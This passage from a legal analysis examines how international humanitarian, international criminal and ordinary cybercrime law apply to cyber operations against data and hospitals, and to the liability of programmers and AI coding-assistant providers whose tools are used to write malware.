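If data is an object, the military records are a lawful target but the registry is not. The press agency's data is harder to classify. It is normally civilian, but the group also replaces the agency's websites with calls for the government's supporters to defect, and armies have long directed propaganda at civilians. The Cyber Law Toolkit suggests that customary law may contain an exception for such operations. That exception could cover the new messages, but spreading propaganda doesn't seem to require deleting a news archive.

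If data is not an object, the rule of distinction permits all three deletions. Under the expansive reading, their legality depends on what the records are for, which may not be clear from the commands that delete them.

The restrictive reading also has an odd consequence for military data. Biggio and Kastelic explain that under this reading the army's simulation software cannot be a military objective, because only an object can be one, although the servers and the building can. Article 48 of the Protocol limits operations to military objectives, so taken literally it would forbid an army to delete the enemy's missile inventory but allow it to blow up the computer that holds it. The Cyber Law Toolkit avoids this result by treating data, on the restrictive reading, as outside the definition, so data does not have to be a military objective before an army may delete it.

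Mačák also considered whether data could be a military objective without being an object. The Protocol's definition begins "In so far as objects are concerned", so it leaves room for military objectives that are not objects. But lawyers have traditionally placed people in that category, and the tests for people, such as whether someone is a combatant, do not work for data.

If data counts as an object, military data becomes a lawful target in its own right. This can also add to an attacker's duties. When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the Protocol requires an attacker to choose the one it can attack with the least expected danger to civilians. Biggio and Kastelic conclude that an army might therefore have to delete the simulation data instead of burning down the data centre.

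### Copying and locking data

The wider reading protects data against destruction but offers little protection against theft. Geiß and Lahmann describe a fictional case in which a military unit copies emails from an oil company in a country where homosexuality is a crime. One email reveals that two employees are gay, and the unit leaks it to newspapers. The employees face prosecution and death threats, but the original data is intact, so copying it is not an attack even if data is an object.

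Ransomware falls somewhere between blocking data and deleting it. It encrypts files so that their owner cannot use them, and the attacker may or may not hold a working key. According to Geiß and Lahmann, Schmitt argued that merely blocking the transmission of data would not be enough for an attack. Geiß and Lahmann say encryption arguably changes the data itself, even where a key exists. If no key exists, the owner has lost the data, just as if the attacker had deleted it.

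Geiß and Lahmann would instead ask which kinds of data deserve protection in war, and from what, whether or not data is an object. They suggest discussing a ban on leaking sensitive personal data or using it for blackmail, but accept that a general ban on wartime espionage is inconceivable. Existing privacy law offers little help. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation still requires a hospital or bank to secure its records during a war, but does not appear to cover what an army does with the records it steals.

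## What protects hospitals from cyber operations?

The parties to an armed conflict must "respect and protect" medical staff, medical units and medical transports at all times. This duty forbids much more than attacks, so a hospital's protection, unlike that of a pension agency's computers, mostly does not depend on the disputed questions of whether disabling a system is an attack and whether data is an object.

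The duty to protect hospitals comes from the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols, and is also customary law in both civil wars and wars between states. Rules 131 to 134 of the second Tallinn Manual apply it to cyber operations. They follow Rules 70 to 73 of the first edition, Schmitt (2013), *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, whose commentary includes several examples.

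### Respect and protect

One of the two duties in Rule 131 is to *respect* hospitals, which means not stopping or hindering their medical work. The Tallinn experts give the example of an operation that alters a medical helicopter's GPS data to misdirect it. They thought this would be unlawful even though it was not an attack. In practice it might also be an attack, since a badly injured patient on board could foreseeably die, but a lawyer can call the operation illegal without settling that point.

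CCDCOE's *Protection of medical units during armed conflict* quotes an ICRC commentary saying that the duty also rules out blocking supplies. On that view, an army may not disable the software a hospital uses to order blood or oxygen, even if the wards have enough for now.

To *protect* a hospital means to take active steps so that others respect it. An army that controls the area around a hospital and has the skills to defend the hospital's network against hacktivists must do so as far as is feasible.

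The experts think Rule 131 does not cover incidental interference, such as when an army blocks all enemy communications and a hospital loses its connection too. The Oxford Statement, a text by international lawyers that CCDCOE also quotes, sets a stricter standard, under which the parties must take all feasible precautions against incidental harm from cyber operations. If the experts are right, a hospital that loses power because an army has switched off the regional grid has to rely largely on the ordinary rules, including the disputed definition of an attack.

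### Medical computers and data

Rule 132 extends the duty to computers, networks and data that form "an integral part of the operations or administration" of a medical unit. Examples in the commentary include data that medical equipment needs to work properly, data that tracks medical supplies, and the personal records that staff need to treat patients. Nobody may delete or alter those records, or do anything else to them by cyber means that would harm a patient's care, even if the operation is not an attack.

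The rule protects data because of what the data does for patients, so it applies whether or not data is an "object". The table compares a hospital with a civilian tax office, assuming nobody expects injury or physical damage.

| Wartime operation | Tax office, on the restrictive reading | Hospital, on either reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the computers for a day | Not an attack | Breaches the duty to respect |
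| Delete or alter records that staff need | Not an attack | Breaches the duty to respect |
| Look around the network without damaging anything | Not an attack | Lawful if the purpose is to check for military misuse |
| Copy personal records | Not an attack | Unclear if the copying does not affect anyone's care |

The last row shows a gap. Someone who steals psychiatric records and publishes them can do great harm without interrupting any appointments. The commentary does not say that such a theft obstructs medical work, though a lawyer could argue that it does because patients who fear exposure will stay away. The commentary also limits the protected data to what is "essential" for a medical unit's operation, which probably leaves out old billing files and perhaps a research archive.

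The protection of hospital data is much less controversial than the protection of civilian data in general. France supported it in its 2019 position, and the ICRC supports it too. Zhou, an ICRC legal adviser, wrote in 2026 that participants in discussions so far have recognised that the existing rules on specially protected objects extend to the data those objects rely on. According to Zhou, the open question is how to make the protection work in practice.

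States have also made more general commitments. In 2024, the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted a resolution on protecting civilians from digital operations in armed conflict. According to CADE, it affirmed that IHL protects civilian populations and infrastructure from the risks of such operations. The ICRC is now working with Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico and Switzerland on a fuller document about how IHL applies to them. They published a first draft on 1 April 2026 and aimed to finish by the end of the year. Safeguarding medical services is one of the subjects under discussion.

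### Marking a hospital's systems

A red cross on a hospital's roof identifies the building to pilots, but it doesn't show cyber operators which servers are medical. Under Rule 133, the parties should therefore take all feasible measures to identify medical computers and data, including by electronic markings.

The experts imagine an army that keeps its medical files in a commercial cloud data centre. It tells the enemy that these files all have the extension ".mil.med.B" and that it will use this extension for nothing else. The enemy checks the claim through its own intelligence and builds protection for those files into its planning. Both sides have then complied with the rule.

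Medical systems are protected because of their medical function, so an army that fails to mark them does not lose the protection. Marking mainly helps attackers who want to obey the law identify these systems, but it may also help extortionists find a hospital's servers. The ICRC is nevertheless still working on a "digital emblem", a recognised sign for protected systems.

### How a hospital loses its protection

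Under Rule 134, a medical unit keeps its special protection unless someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit "acts harmful to the enemy". These include gathering intelligence and passing on military messages. Treating wounded soldiers, posting sentries, and storing weapons taken from patients until someone can collect them are not harmful acts.

The experts apply the same approach to software. A hospital may install a program that detects intruders. Its computers may even contain a program that could generate a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. The system as a whole stays protected, but the program becomes a lawful target if someone uses or is going to use it for military purposes and it meets the other conditions for a military objective.

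Even after a hospital is misused, an attacker must give a warning before attacking and, where appropriate, allow a reasonable time for the misuse to stop. The warning can be an email to the hospital, a radio message or a press release, provided it is likely enough to be received. The attacker can shorten the deadline or leave it out if the misuse is causing immediate serious harm. An ordinary civilian office has less protection. It becomes a lawful target as soon as it meets the definition of a military objective, and the general duty to warn applies only if circumstances allow.

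After a hospital loses its protection, its patients remain protected people, and the attacker must still count the expected harm to them in the proportionality assessment.

### When a breach is also a war crime

The Rome Statute contains two crimes that cover attacks on hospitals, each with one version for wars between states and another for civil wars. The first is intentionally directing attacks against hospitals and places where the sick and wounded are collected, provided they are not military objectives. The second is intentionally directing attacks against medical buildings, material, units, transport and staff that use the emblems of the Geneva Conventions.

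Both hospital crimes require an *attack*, so a criminal trial may depend on whether lost functionality alone counts as one, a question that doesn't matter for the duty to respect. Suppose a soldier locks an eye clinic's appointment system for a morning, and nobody could expect an injury. The soldier has breached IHL, but neither crime covers the operation on the restrictive reading, because lost functionality alone is not an attack.

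A prosecutor can avoid the dispute if injury or death was foreseeable. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 20*, another worked case from the Cyber Law Toolkit, ransomware disables computers in 30% of a country's hospitals. The analysis concludes that an operation on this scale is an attack even if loss of functionality does not count as damage, because it can reasonably be expected to cause injury or death.

The prosecutor must also prove that the conduct was connected to an armed conflict and that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. Malware that escapes from a military network and reaches a hospital by accident would probably not lead to a conviction under the Rome Statute. The second crime is also harder to prove when a hospital server doesn't carry the emblem. The server keeps its protection under IHL, but a defence lawyer could argue that it falls outside the crime. The court's Elements of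 Crimes reduce this problem by allowing another method of identification in place of the emblem, which might include an agreed file extension.

Prosecutors can also bring charges that do not depend on the emblem. Wilmshurst and colleagues suggest that someone who intentionally uses ransomware during an armed conflict to lock hospital staff out and prevent emergency care could be charged with directing attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Outside war, causing deaths by disabling medical infrastructure can be part of a crime against humanity, but only within a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. A gang that extorts money from one hospital would not normally meet that condition.

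### What happens to patients

Foreseeability depends partly on evidence, and until recently there was little beyond news reports. Nurses and doctors described working on paper, without scans or patient histories, but their accounts did not show how many patients were harmed. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) gives an estimate for the United States.

*Hacked to Pieces*, the working-paper version of a study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, links a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. It covers 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It compares each attacked hospital with others in the same state but outside its local hospital market, because nearby hospitals take in diverted patients.

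In the first week of a ransomware attack on a hospital, the number of patients fell by 17–24%, then recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The working paper also reports that 26% fewer patients arrived at the emergency department by ambulance and that outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44%.

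Deaths are harder to measure because a hospital under attack sends some patients elsewhere, so the people it admits that week may be more or less ill than usual. The researchers therefore focused on patients already in hospital when the attack was discovered. The published abstract reports that their in-hospital mortality rose by 34–38%.

In the working paper, the estimated rise in mortality depends on which hospitals are used for comparison. Mortality rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, relative to other hospitals in the same state, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Relative to hospitals that were attacked later, it rose by 1.2 points, or 36%. These estimates imply roughly one extra death for every 80 to 130 Medicare patients in hospital when an attack began. For the 31 attacks that led to reports of diverted ambulances or delayed care,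 the increase was 1.3 to 1.9 points. Among Black patients, it was about 2.2 points.

However, McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died during an attack might have died within weeks anyway. They also found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, although these took in most of the displaced patients.

The study gives a planner good reason to expect deaths from a serious attack on a busy hospital, but it cannot show that a particular attack killed a particular patient, which a homicide prosecutor must prove. In 2020, a ransomware attack disrupted Düsseldorf University Hospital, and an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to a hospital farther away, where she died. German authorities investigated a possible negligent homicide but could not establish that the attack had caused her death. She was already so ill that prosecutors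 did not think the delay had changed the outcome.

Civil courts have not resolved the issue either. A US lawsuit alleged that a hospital's negligence during a ransomware attack contributed to a baby's death. The hospital denied responsibility, and SecureWorld (2024) reports that the case settled for an undisclosed amount.

The clearest link so far between a cyberattack and a patient's death comes from London. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several of the city's hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone operations and appointments. A year later, King's College Hospital's NHS trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its safety review found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. That finding is stronger than anything in the Düsseldorf case, but it doesn't prove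 homicide.

Under international humanitarian law, a cyber operation is an attack if it is reasonably expected to cause harm, and interfering with a hospital's medical work is enough to breach the duty to respect it. Neither rule requires proof that harm occurred.

### Outside armed conflict

The attacks in Düsseldorf and London did not take place in a war involving those hospitals, so the duty to respect and protect did not apply. That leaves national criminal law and, if a state is behind the attack, peacetime international law.

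CCDCOE explores the difference with a fictional country, State A, whose public hospitals all use the same administration software. Ransomware locks their computers for three days. Two patients die on the way to private hospitals, though investigators cannot tell whether prompt admission would have saved them. The authorities also lose the test results they need to trace an infectious disease. The suspects are State B, a political rival, and State C, which is already at war with State A.

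If State C did it as part of the war, it breached the duty to respect and protect medical units. If State B did it, the analysis is much longer:

- **Sovereignty.** The operation probably violates State A's sovereignty, because it disabled systems there and interfered with disease control, which is a government function. France would find a violation in the break-in alone. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can breach.
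- **Non-intervention.** Running public hospitals is State A's own business, but the rule also requires coercion. If coercion means trying to force a government to change its policy, the facts do not show it. If depriving a government of control over its hospitals is enough, they do.
- **Use of force.** The operation is unlikely to qualify. It caused no physical damage, any link to the deaths is indirect, and nothing suggests that it was military in character.
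- **Human rights.** The patients have rights to life and health, but State B may not owe them any duties, since they live abroad and it controls neither them nor the territory. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a broader view and would include people whose right to life a state affects in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". It is unclear whether that view is the law.

A ransomware attack on these computers is therefore plainly unlawful if it comes from the wartime enemy. If the same attack comes from the rival, State B, it is very probably unlawful, though lawyers would dispute the reasons. CCDCOE adds that State B's operation could arguably start an armed conflict by itself, because disrupting so many hospitals makes injury or death foreseeable, but it is unclear whether states would accept this.

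Scenario 20 does not examine due diligence, the duty of a state not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. This duty matters most when a government knows that a criminal gang is operating from its country and does nothing. The 2013 Tallinn Manual includes a version of the duty as Rule 5. Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace, and even if it does, a government that does not know about the gang has not breached it.

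### Where the protection is uncertain

Gillard (2026), in a paper for Chatham House, explains that the special protection covers only medical facilities and staff that belong to a party to the conflict, or that a party has authorised and still controls. A facility's name, including one given in a prompt, is therefore not enough to establish which rules apply. A private clinic without authorisation is an ordinary civilian object. An army still may not attack it, but whether the army may lock the clinic's computers for a day depends on the disputes about functionality and data.

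Military hospitals are medical units, so their computers and records have the same protection as a civilian hospital's. A soldier who asks for code to wipe an enemy field hospital's records is asking for help with an unlawful act, even though the enemy's army owns the hospital and most of the patients are soldiers.

Suppliers are harder to classify. The First Additional Protocol defines medical units by their purpose, which includes diagnosis, and gives blood transfusion centres as an example. A wartime equivalent of Synnovis would probably qualify if it had official authorisation and did only medical work, but a company that sells payroll software to hospitals and supermarkets would not. Protection under Rule 132, however, depends on what a system does for a medical unit, so a hospital's copy of the vendor's staff rota program could be protected while the vendor's own office is not. If an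 attacker sends a malicious update through the vendor, expecting it to shut down hospitals along with the vendor's other customers, the experts' exception for incidental interference becomes difficult to apply, because the attacker foresaw the harm to hospitals but may not have wanted it.

Schmitt's 2013 edition notes that medical and military data can sit in the same data centre, on the same server or even on the same computer. The military use may make the server a lawful target, but the patient records do not become military data. If the attacker can delete only the military files, wiping the whole server is hard to justify. Wilmshurst and colleagues report that the ICC prosecutor takes a similar view of objects with both civilian and military uses. An attack on such an object may be prosecuted as an attack on civilians if its effect on them is indiscriminate and disproportionate, at least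 if the attacker could have isolated the military part and chose not to.

Keeping military and civilian data apart from the start would be safer. Zhou recommends that states separate military from civilian components in peacetime. Many hospitals, though, do not choose who else uses their cloud provider's servers. According to CADE, the ICRC asked the UN Global Mechanism in July 2026 to consider how to protect data centres that military operations may endanger.

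Criminals do not need special code to attack a hospital. McGlave and colleagues describe a common criminal business model in which one group writes the ransomware and others pay to use it, so criminals can use the same program against a hospital or a furniture maker. By contrast, the medical target is visible in the code of a program that changes an infusion pump's settings. But even then, a manufacturer could be using the program to test a pump's security in a laboratory.

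## When does writing code make someone a participant?

A programmer who writes malware for use in a war can become a participant in two legal senses. The enemy may gain the right to attack the programmer, and a court may be able to convict the programmer of a war crime. The tests are different, so a person can meet only one of them. For example, a civilian who writes code to disable an enemy radar becomes a lawful target for a time, but IHL allows the operation itself. Helping an army erase the other side's pension records may be assisting a war crime, but it probably does not make a civilian a lawful target.

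### Losing protection from attack

Civilians have supported nearly every war. Their logistic, economic, administrative and political help seldom puts their protected status in doubt if it is indirect and far from the battlefield (Wallace, Reeves and Powell, 2021, *Direct Participation in Hostilities in the Age of Cyber*). Civilians lose their protection only while they take a "direct" part in hostilities, which the treaties do not define. The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance published in 2009 after several years of expert meetings, proposes three criteria, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation.

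The first part is a threshold of harm. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among protected people and objects. Military harm need not be physical, so breaking into an army's network to read its messages can be enough. But cutting off civilians' electricity or manipulating their computer networks does not meet the threshold unless it has a military effect or causes physical harm, even where IHL forbids the act. This fits awkwardly with the ICRC's broad view of "attack", under which merely disabling a civilian network could count as one. The guidance treats attacks on civilians as the clearest case of non-military harm that meets the threshold, yet disabling that network could still fall short.

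The second part is direct causation, which the ICRC explains as harm brought about "in one causal step". Making ammunition, for example, can be indispensable to the harm and still be indirect. An unbroken chain of events between the act and the harm is not enough either, so someone who assembles a roadside bomb in a workshop contributes indirectly, while the person who plants it participates directly. Since modern operations divide the work among many people, the guidance also covers anyone whose act is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation. In a drone strike, that includes the computer specialists who fly the aircraft, the people who mark the target and the radio operators who pass on orders.

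The last part is a link to the conflict, or "belligerent nexus". The act must be designed to support one party by harming another. This depends on the act's objective purpose, not the person's private motives, so a civilian can still lose protection even if an army forced them to take part. A thief who hacks a government's bank account for personal gain does not meet the test. Some of the Tallinn experts would make an exception if the theft was meant to pay for particular military operations.

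### Preparing an act or building capacity

Programmers usually finish their work before an attack begins, so their status depends mainly on how the law treats preparation. The ICRC counts preparation for a specific hostile act as direct participation, but not work that builds a party's general capacity to fight.

Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack in the combat zone is direct participation, even if the aircraft leaves the next day and the crew chooses the target in flight. Moving the same bombs from a factory to a storehouse for unspecified future use is indirect participation. Distance and timing are only clues to whether participation is direct.

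Scientific research and the design and production of weapons normally count as indirect participation. The experts agreed that workers in an ammunition factory keep their protection from direct attack. They were less sure about scientists whose knowledge might decide a war, such as the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War. A programmer with a rare ability to break into missile systems might raise the same doubt, but few programmers are that important.

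### Three ways to supply malware

The Tallinn experts generally accepted the ICRC's three criteria for direct participation and applied them to malware in their commentary on civilian participants (Rule 35 in the 2013 manual, edited by Schmitt, and Rule 97 in the 2017 edition). Under the 2013 text, finding particular vulnerabilities in a targeted system and designing malware to exploit them both clearly count as direct participation. Writing malware and posting it openly online does not count, even if a fighter later uses it. Neither does general maintenance of computers that are later used in the fighting.

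The experts could not agree on whether supplying malware to people who will clearly use it for attacks is closely enough connected to the later attack when the programmer does not know the intended target.

The ICRC's aircraft example suggests that a programmer may participate directly in hostilities even without knowing the target. Ground crew who load bombs for tomorrow's mission participate directly even if nobody has picked a target yet. A programmer who delivers malware for a raid that a military unit has already planned is in much the same position. If the unit stores the malware for later use, the programmer looks more like the driver who takes bombs to the storehouse, who does not participate directly. But the ICRC's experts disagreed over whether making improvised bombs could sometimes be preparation for a concrete operation, and a small team that builds malware for one armed group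 raises the same question.

The examples also leave out code that is both tailored and public. Suppose someone writes a program that works only against one army's command system and posts it where the other army's hackers will find it. The program's design suggests a link to the conflict, but if nobody has planned an operation, the author has probably only added to one side's capacity.

The experts also disagreed about defensive code. Some thought that strengthening one's own forces necessarily weakens the enemy's relative position, citing the maintenance of passive defences on military systems as an example. On that view, a civilian who patches an army's servers may be a lawful target. The ICRC's guidance suggests otherwise, since it does not count work that merely maintains a party's capacity as participation.

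A programmer who participates loses protection only for a limited time. Schmitt records the majority's view that participation begins when a person joins the planning of an operation and ends when that person's active role ends. A programmer who delivers a logic bomb, a program set to go off later, and then leaves the operation would therefore regain protection before the bomb does any damage. When someone participates repeatedly, some experts would treat each operation separately, while others would treat a hacker who carried out seven attacks in a month as a target for the whole month.

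### Are a provider's engineers direct participants?

Suppose the engineers at an AI provider know from abuse reports that some people use their coding assistant to build malware, but they don't know about a particular soldier's request. Under the ICRC's test, they are not direct participants. Training a general coding model is further from the harm than making ammunition, which has a military purpose. The model adds to the capacity of anyone who uses it, and the engineers did not design it to help one side.

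The engineers would not lose their protection just by learning more about the soldier's plans, because their work would still fail the causation test. For the same reason, they don't need the ICRC's exception for civilians who are completely unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know that the truck contains a remote-controlled bomb. They would lose their protection if they did different work, such as adapting the model's output to the air-defence network that the soldier's unit plans to disable.

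Civilians who are protected from attack may still work in a place that is a lawful target. The ICRC considers a truck carrying ammunition from a factory to a port a legitimate target, but its civilian driver remains protected, and the attacker must count the driver in the proportionality assessment. By the same reasoning, an enemy might lawfully attack a data centre that runs a model for an army, but would have to count the technicians inside as civilians.

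### Who can face charges at the International Criminal Court

Losing protection is not a punishment, and the ICRC stresses that it does not depend on having committed a crime. A separate body of law governs criminal responsibility for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. At the ICC, the main provision is Article 25 of the Rome Statute.

The court tries only natural persons, so if prosecutors believed that a coding assistant had contributed to a war crime, they would have to charge someone such as the user, an engineer or the provider's chief executive. A user who has the assistant write malware and then launches it against a hospital is a perpetrator, just as if they had written every line themselves.

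The ICC prosecutor's final policy on cyber-enabled crimes covers people who help with an attack as well as those who carry it out. GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster, quotes a commitment in the policy to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators". Wilmshurst and colleagues report that the prosecutor's office also promises to investigate alleged crimes committed in the course of business as it would any others. According to an example in the office's draft, paying for the malware can be enough to make someone a participant.

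CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse*, a commentary for companies that run internet infrastructure, stresses that the policy does not regulate that infrastructure or extend the court's jurisdiction to ordinary cybercrime. Cases must also be grave enough for the court to take, which according to the draft often means serious harm to large numbers of people. Wilmshurst and colleagues expect the typical suspect to be someone who orders or plans crimes at a middle or high level, rather than the hacker who carries them out.

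There must also be a crime to take part in. If the soldier's malware disables an enemy radar lawfully, nobody who helped write it has assisted a war crime.

### Writing the code as part of a joint plan

A programmer can be as guilty as the person who launches the attack, because Article 25 treats people who commit a crime together as perpetrators. They must share a criminal plan, and each must make a contribution without which the crime would not have happened in the way it did. Wilmshurst and colleagues describe a division of labour in which one person scans the target for weaknesses, another codes the malware and a third decides when to use it.

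A provider's staff would not normally fall into this category, however useful their product was, because they have not agreed on a plan with the user. Knowing in general that misuse occurs does not amount to such an agreement.

### Helping someone else commit the crime

Aiding and abetting does not require a joint plan. The help can be physical or psychological. It can come before or during the crime, or afterwards if the helper promised it in advance. It must have some effect on the crime, though lawyers disagree about how large that effect must be. The helper does not need to know every detail of the crime.

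The mental element is much harder to prove. Under the Rome Statute, the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Wilmshurst and colleagues call this a rather high requirement and contrast it with English law, where a helper who intends to assist can be liable even if indifferent to whether the crime happens.

They apply the rule to the chief executives of digital services, mainly social media platforms whose algorithms spread calls to violence. Running such a platform might count as assistance, but in many cases the executives will lack the required purpose. The answer could be different if an authoritarian leader set up domestic providers to support the regime's crimes. A close parallel to that case would be a company that develops a coding assistant for a government's campaign against a minority, but not one that sells a general assistant to millions of customers.

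The UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required less. In its 1998 *Furundžija* judgment, the trial judges held that a helper need only know that the help assists the crime. The helper need not share the perpetrator's intent. The helper also need not know exactly which crime will follow, as long as the helper is aware that the perpetrator will probably commit one of several crimes and the perpetrator then does so.

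In 2013 the tribunal's appeals chamber acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, because it did not find that the aid he sent to Bosnian Serb forces was specifically directed at their crimes. This added requirement of "specific direction" would have protected many suppliers, but the chamber rejected it the following year in the *Šainović* case.

A prosecutor using the tribunal's standard against a provider's engineers would probably rely on the passage about probable crimes, and argue that the engineers knew some user would eventually commit one. This would stretch the rule a long way, because the passage concerns a helper who knows what a particular perpetrator is likely to do, while the engineers know only that a few accounts among millions are dangerous. The difference between purpose and knowledge matters much more once the engineers learn which accounts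 those are.

### Contributing to a group's crime

Article 25(3)(d) comes closer to the tribunal's standard. It covers a person who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, either to further the group's criminal activity or knowing that the group intends to commit the crime. The contributor can be someone outside the group. ICC judges have said that not every contribution qualifies, but they have not set a minimum.

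Wilmshurst and colleagues give the example of a group that plans to break into a state's water filtration plants and raise the level of dangerous chemicals in the drinking water. An outsider who knows the plan and wants it to succeed floods the plants' networks with traffic a few days earlier, so that employees cannot use them. The outsider never touches the chemical controls but can still be responsible for contributing to the crime.

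The ICC Office of the Prosecutor suggested in its draft that this form of responsibility might be "especially effective" against people who facilitate cyber-enabled crimes. Rethinking SLIC's *The Easy Way Out* objects that the draft gave no clear basis for that claim. The draft's only example was of cyber operators helping a military unit find victims, which ordinary aiding and abetting would also cover. This criticism of the draft's reasoning is fair, but the appeal to prosecutors is obvious because they can succeed by proving knowledge where purpose would be hard to establish.

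Wilmshurst and colleagues warn that liability for a common purpose can become unbounded without a strict mental element. The knowledge has to concern a particular group's intention, so an AI provider's engineers would not meet the requirement just by being aware that some customers are criminal groups that misuse the product. If that awareness were enough, the engineers could be responsible for every crime those groups committed with the product.

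### Code that nobody uses

A person can also be punished for attempting a crime if they begin to carry it out by taking a "substantial step". Wilmshurst and colleagues leave open whether writing the code is enough, or whether someone must also test it, trigger it or direct it at a target. The question matters in practice because defenders stop many operations before they do harm.

Treating code alone as an attempt would be risky, because the same program may be used by a criminal, a soldier with a lawful target or a security tester. The case for an attempt would be much stronger if the code contained the addresses of a hospital's ventilators and was accompanied by a message setting the date of the attack.

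Under the Rome Statute, a person can be held responsible for assisting a crime only if someone commits or at least attempts it. If a user obtains malware and then does nothing with it, prosecutors cannot charge the supplier with assistance under the Statute, although national law may well allow such a charge.

### When staff learn about a specific plan

Suppose the group that wants to poison the water is fighting in a civil war and uses a commercial coding assistant to prepare its malware. An investigator emails a member of the provider's abuse team the account name, the target and the planned date. The employee could close the account, but leaves it open to keep the income. The group then carries out the attack. The table compares that employee with one who knows only that misuse happens and one who joins in.

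| Test | Knows only that misuse happens | Learns of the plan and leaves the account open | Adapts the malware and wants the plan to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct participation in hostilities | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Joint perpetration | No | No | Yes, if there is a common plan and the work is essential to it |
| Assistance under the Rome Statute | No | Only if the employee meant to help the crime | Yes |
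| Assistance under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard | Probably not | Probably, if the help had a substantial effect | Yes |
| Contribution to a group's crime | No | Possibly | Yes |

The entries in the middle column are the least certain. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor said in March 2025 that cyber-enabled crimes had arisen only at the margins of the court's work. A defence lawyer would argue that continuing an ordinary service is not an intentional contribution to a poisoning. A prosecutor would answer that the service stopped being ordinary once the employee had read the email. Wanting income does not prove that the employee's purpose was to help the crime, but deciding to hide the warning from colleagues might be evidence that it was.

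The employee's managers would probably not be responsible as superiors for the group's acts. Article 28 of the Rome Statute holds superiors responsible for crimes by subordinates they effectively control, and the group, as a customer, is not their subordinate. The managers could be responsible if the employee's own conduct was criminal and they did nothing despite knowing about it or consciously disregarding information about it.

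Notice is harder to define when only a model processes the user's message. A human programmer who read in the chat that the code was for poisoning a city's water would know about the plan. But if an AI assistant answers that message automatically and no employee sees it, nobody at the provider knows about the plan. Article 30 of the statute normally requires intent and knowledge, which prosecutors would have to prove for a particular person. The rule on consciously disregarded information would not help them here, because it concerns superiors' responsibility for their subordinates.

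The prosecutor's draft said only that cases involving AI would follow the same principles as any others, including the need for a guilty mind. The court's bar association, ICCBA, commented on the draft and asked for an explanation of how Article 25 applies when AI systems mediate or influence human decisions. It was especially concerned about systems whose workings are hard to see.

Once a human reviewer reads the conversation, perhaps because a classifier has flagged it, the provider's position is much closer to that of the employee with the email. Wilmshurst and colleagues recommend that technology companies consider carefully whom they serve, especially in areas affected by conflict, and suggest fixed triggers for passing a case to senior staff, as well as procedures for review and internal inquiry. A company that reviewed as little as possible to avoid this position would be doing the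 opposite of what they recommend. The procedures make it more likely that someone will learn of a planned crime, but they also give that person a way to stop the service before it contributes any further.

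## What does ordinary criminal law say about writing attack code?

In many countries, a person can commit a crime by writing a hacking program that nobody ever runs. Ordinary criminal law governs most requests for attack code, because most hacking is unrelated to war. Prosecutors do not need to show that there was an armed conflict or physical damage.

The main treaty behind these laws is the Budapest Convention of 2001. It had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The convention requires its parties to create certain offences in their own law, and prosecutors charge people under that national law.

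### Data and lost functionality

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) reprints the treaty with its official commentary. Articles 2 to 5 cover breaking into a computer, intercepting private transmissions, damaging or deleting data, and seriously hindering a computer's operation. To commit any of these offences, a person must act intentionally and "without right".

The commentary explains that the offence of damaging data is meant to give data protection similar to that of physical objects, and it compares deletion to destroying a physical thing. The dispute over whether data is an "object" therefore does not arise. Someone who wipes a pension database in peacetime has committed the offence even if the agency restores it from a backup an hour later, unless the country has opted to require serious harm. The offence also covers ransomware because it includes "suppressing"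 data, which means making it unavailable to its users.

The offence of hindering a computer covers loss of functionality. Its drafters had in mind denial-of-service attacks and viruses that substantially slow a system, but each country decides how serious the hindrance must be. Copying records, which is not an attack under international humanitarian law, usually involves the crime of illegal access.

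A security tester acts with right if the system's owner or operator authorises the test, even if the test seriously disrupts the system.

### The offence of making a hacking tool

Article 6, on "misuse of devices", deals with people who supply the means for these crimes. It applies to someone who produces, sells, distributes or otherwise makes available a program, or procures one for use. Possession can be enough. The offence has two main conditions:

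- The program must be "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of the offences in Articles 2 to 5.
- The person must intend that someone will use it for such an offence.

The drafters argued at length about the first condition. Covering only programs made exclusively for crime would have made the offence almost impossible to prove, while covering every program would have made guilt depend on intent alone. They compromised on "primarily", which they expected to usually exclude dual-use tools. Article 6 therefore doesn't normally cover a program that lists the open ports on a network, even if intruders find it useful. It is much more likely to cover a program written to get past one pension agency's login and erase its records.

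An author who supplies a dual-use tool to help a particular hacker can still be guilty of aiding and abetting. Article 11 of the convention also requires countries to punish aiding and abetting if the helper intends the crime to happen.

Under the second paragraph of Article 6, there is no liability if the purpose is not criminal, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". A tester may therefore write a working exploit for a client who has agreed to the test. The exception does not depend on a licence or a job title. But it offers little protection to a well-meaning researcher who plans to break into a stranger's server to show that it is insecure, because the break-in is an offence unless national law requires a dishonest motive.

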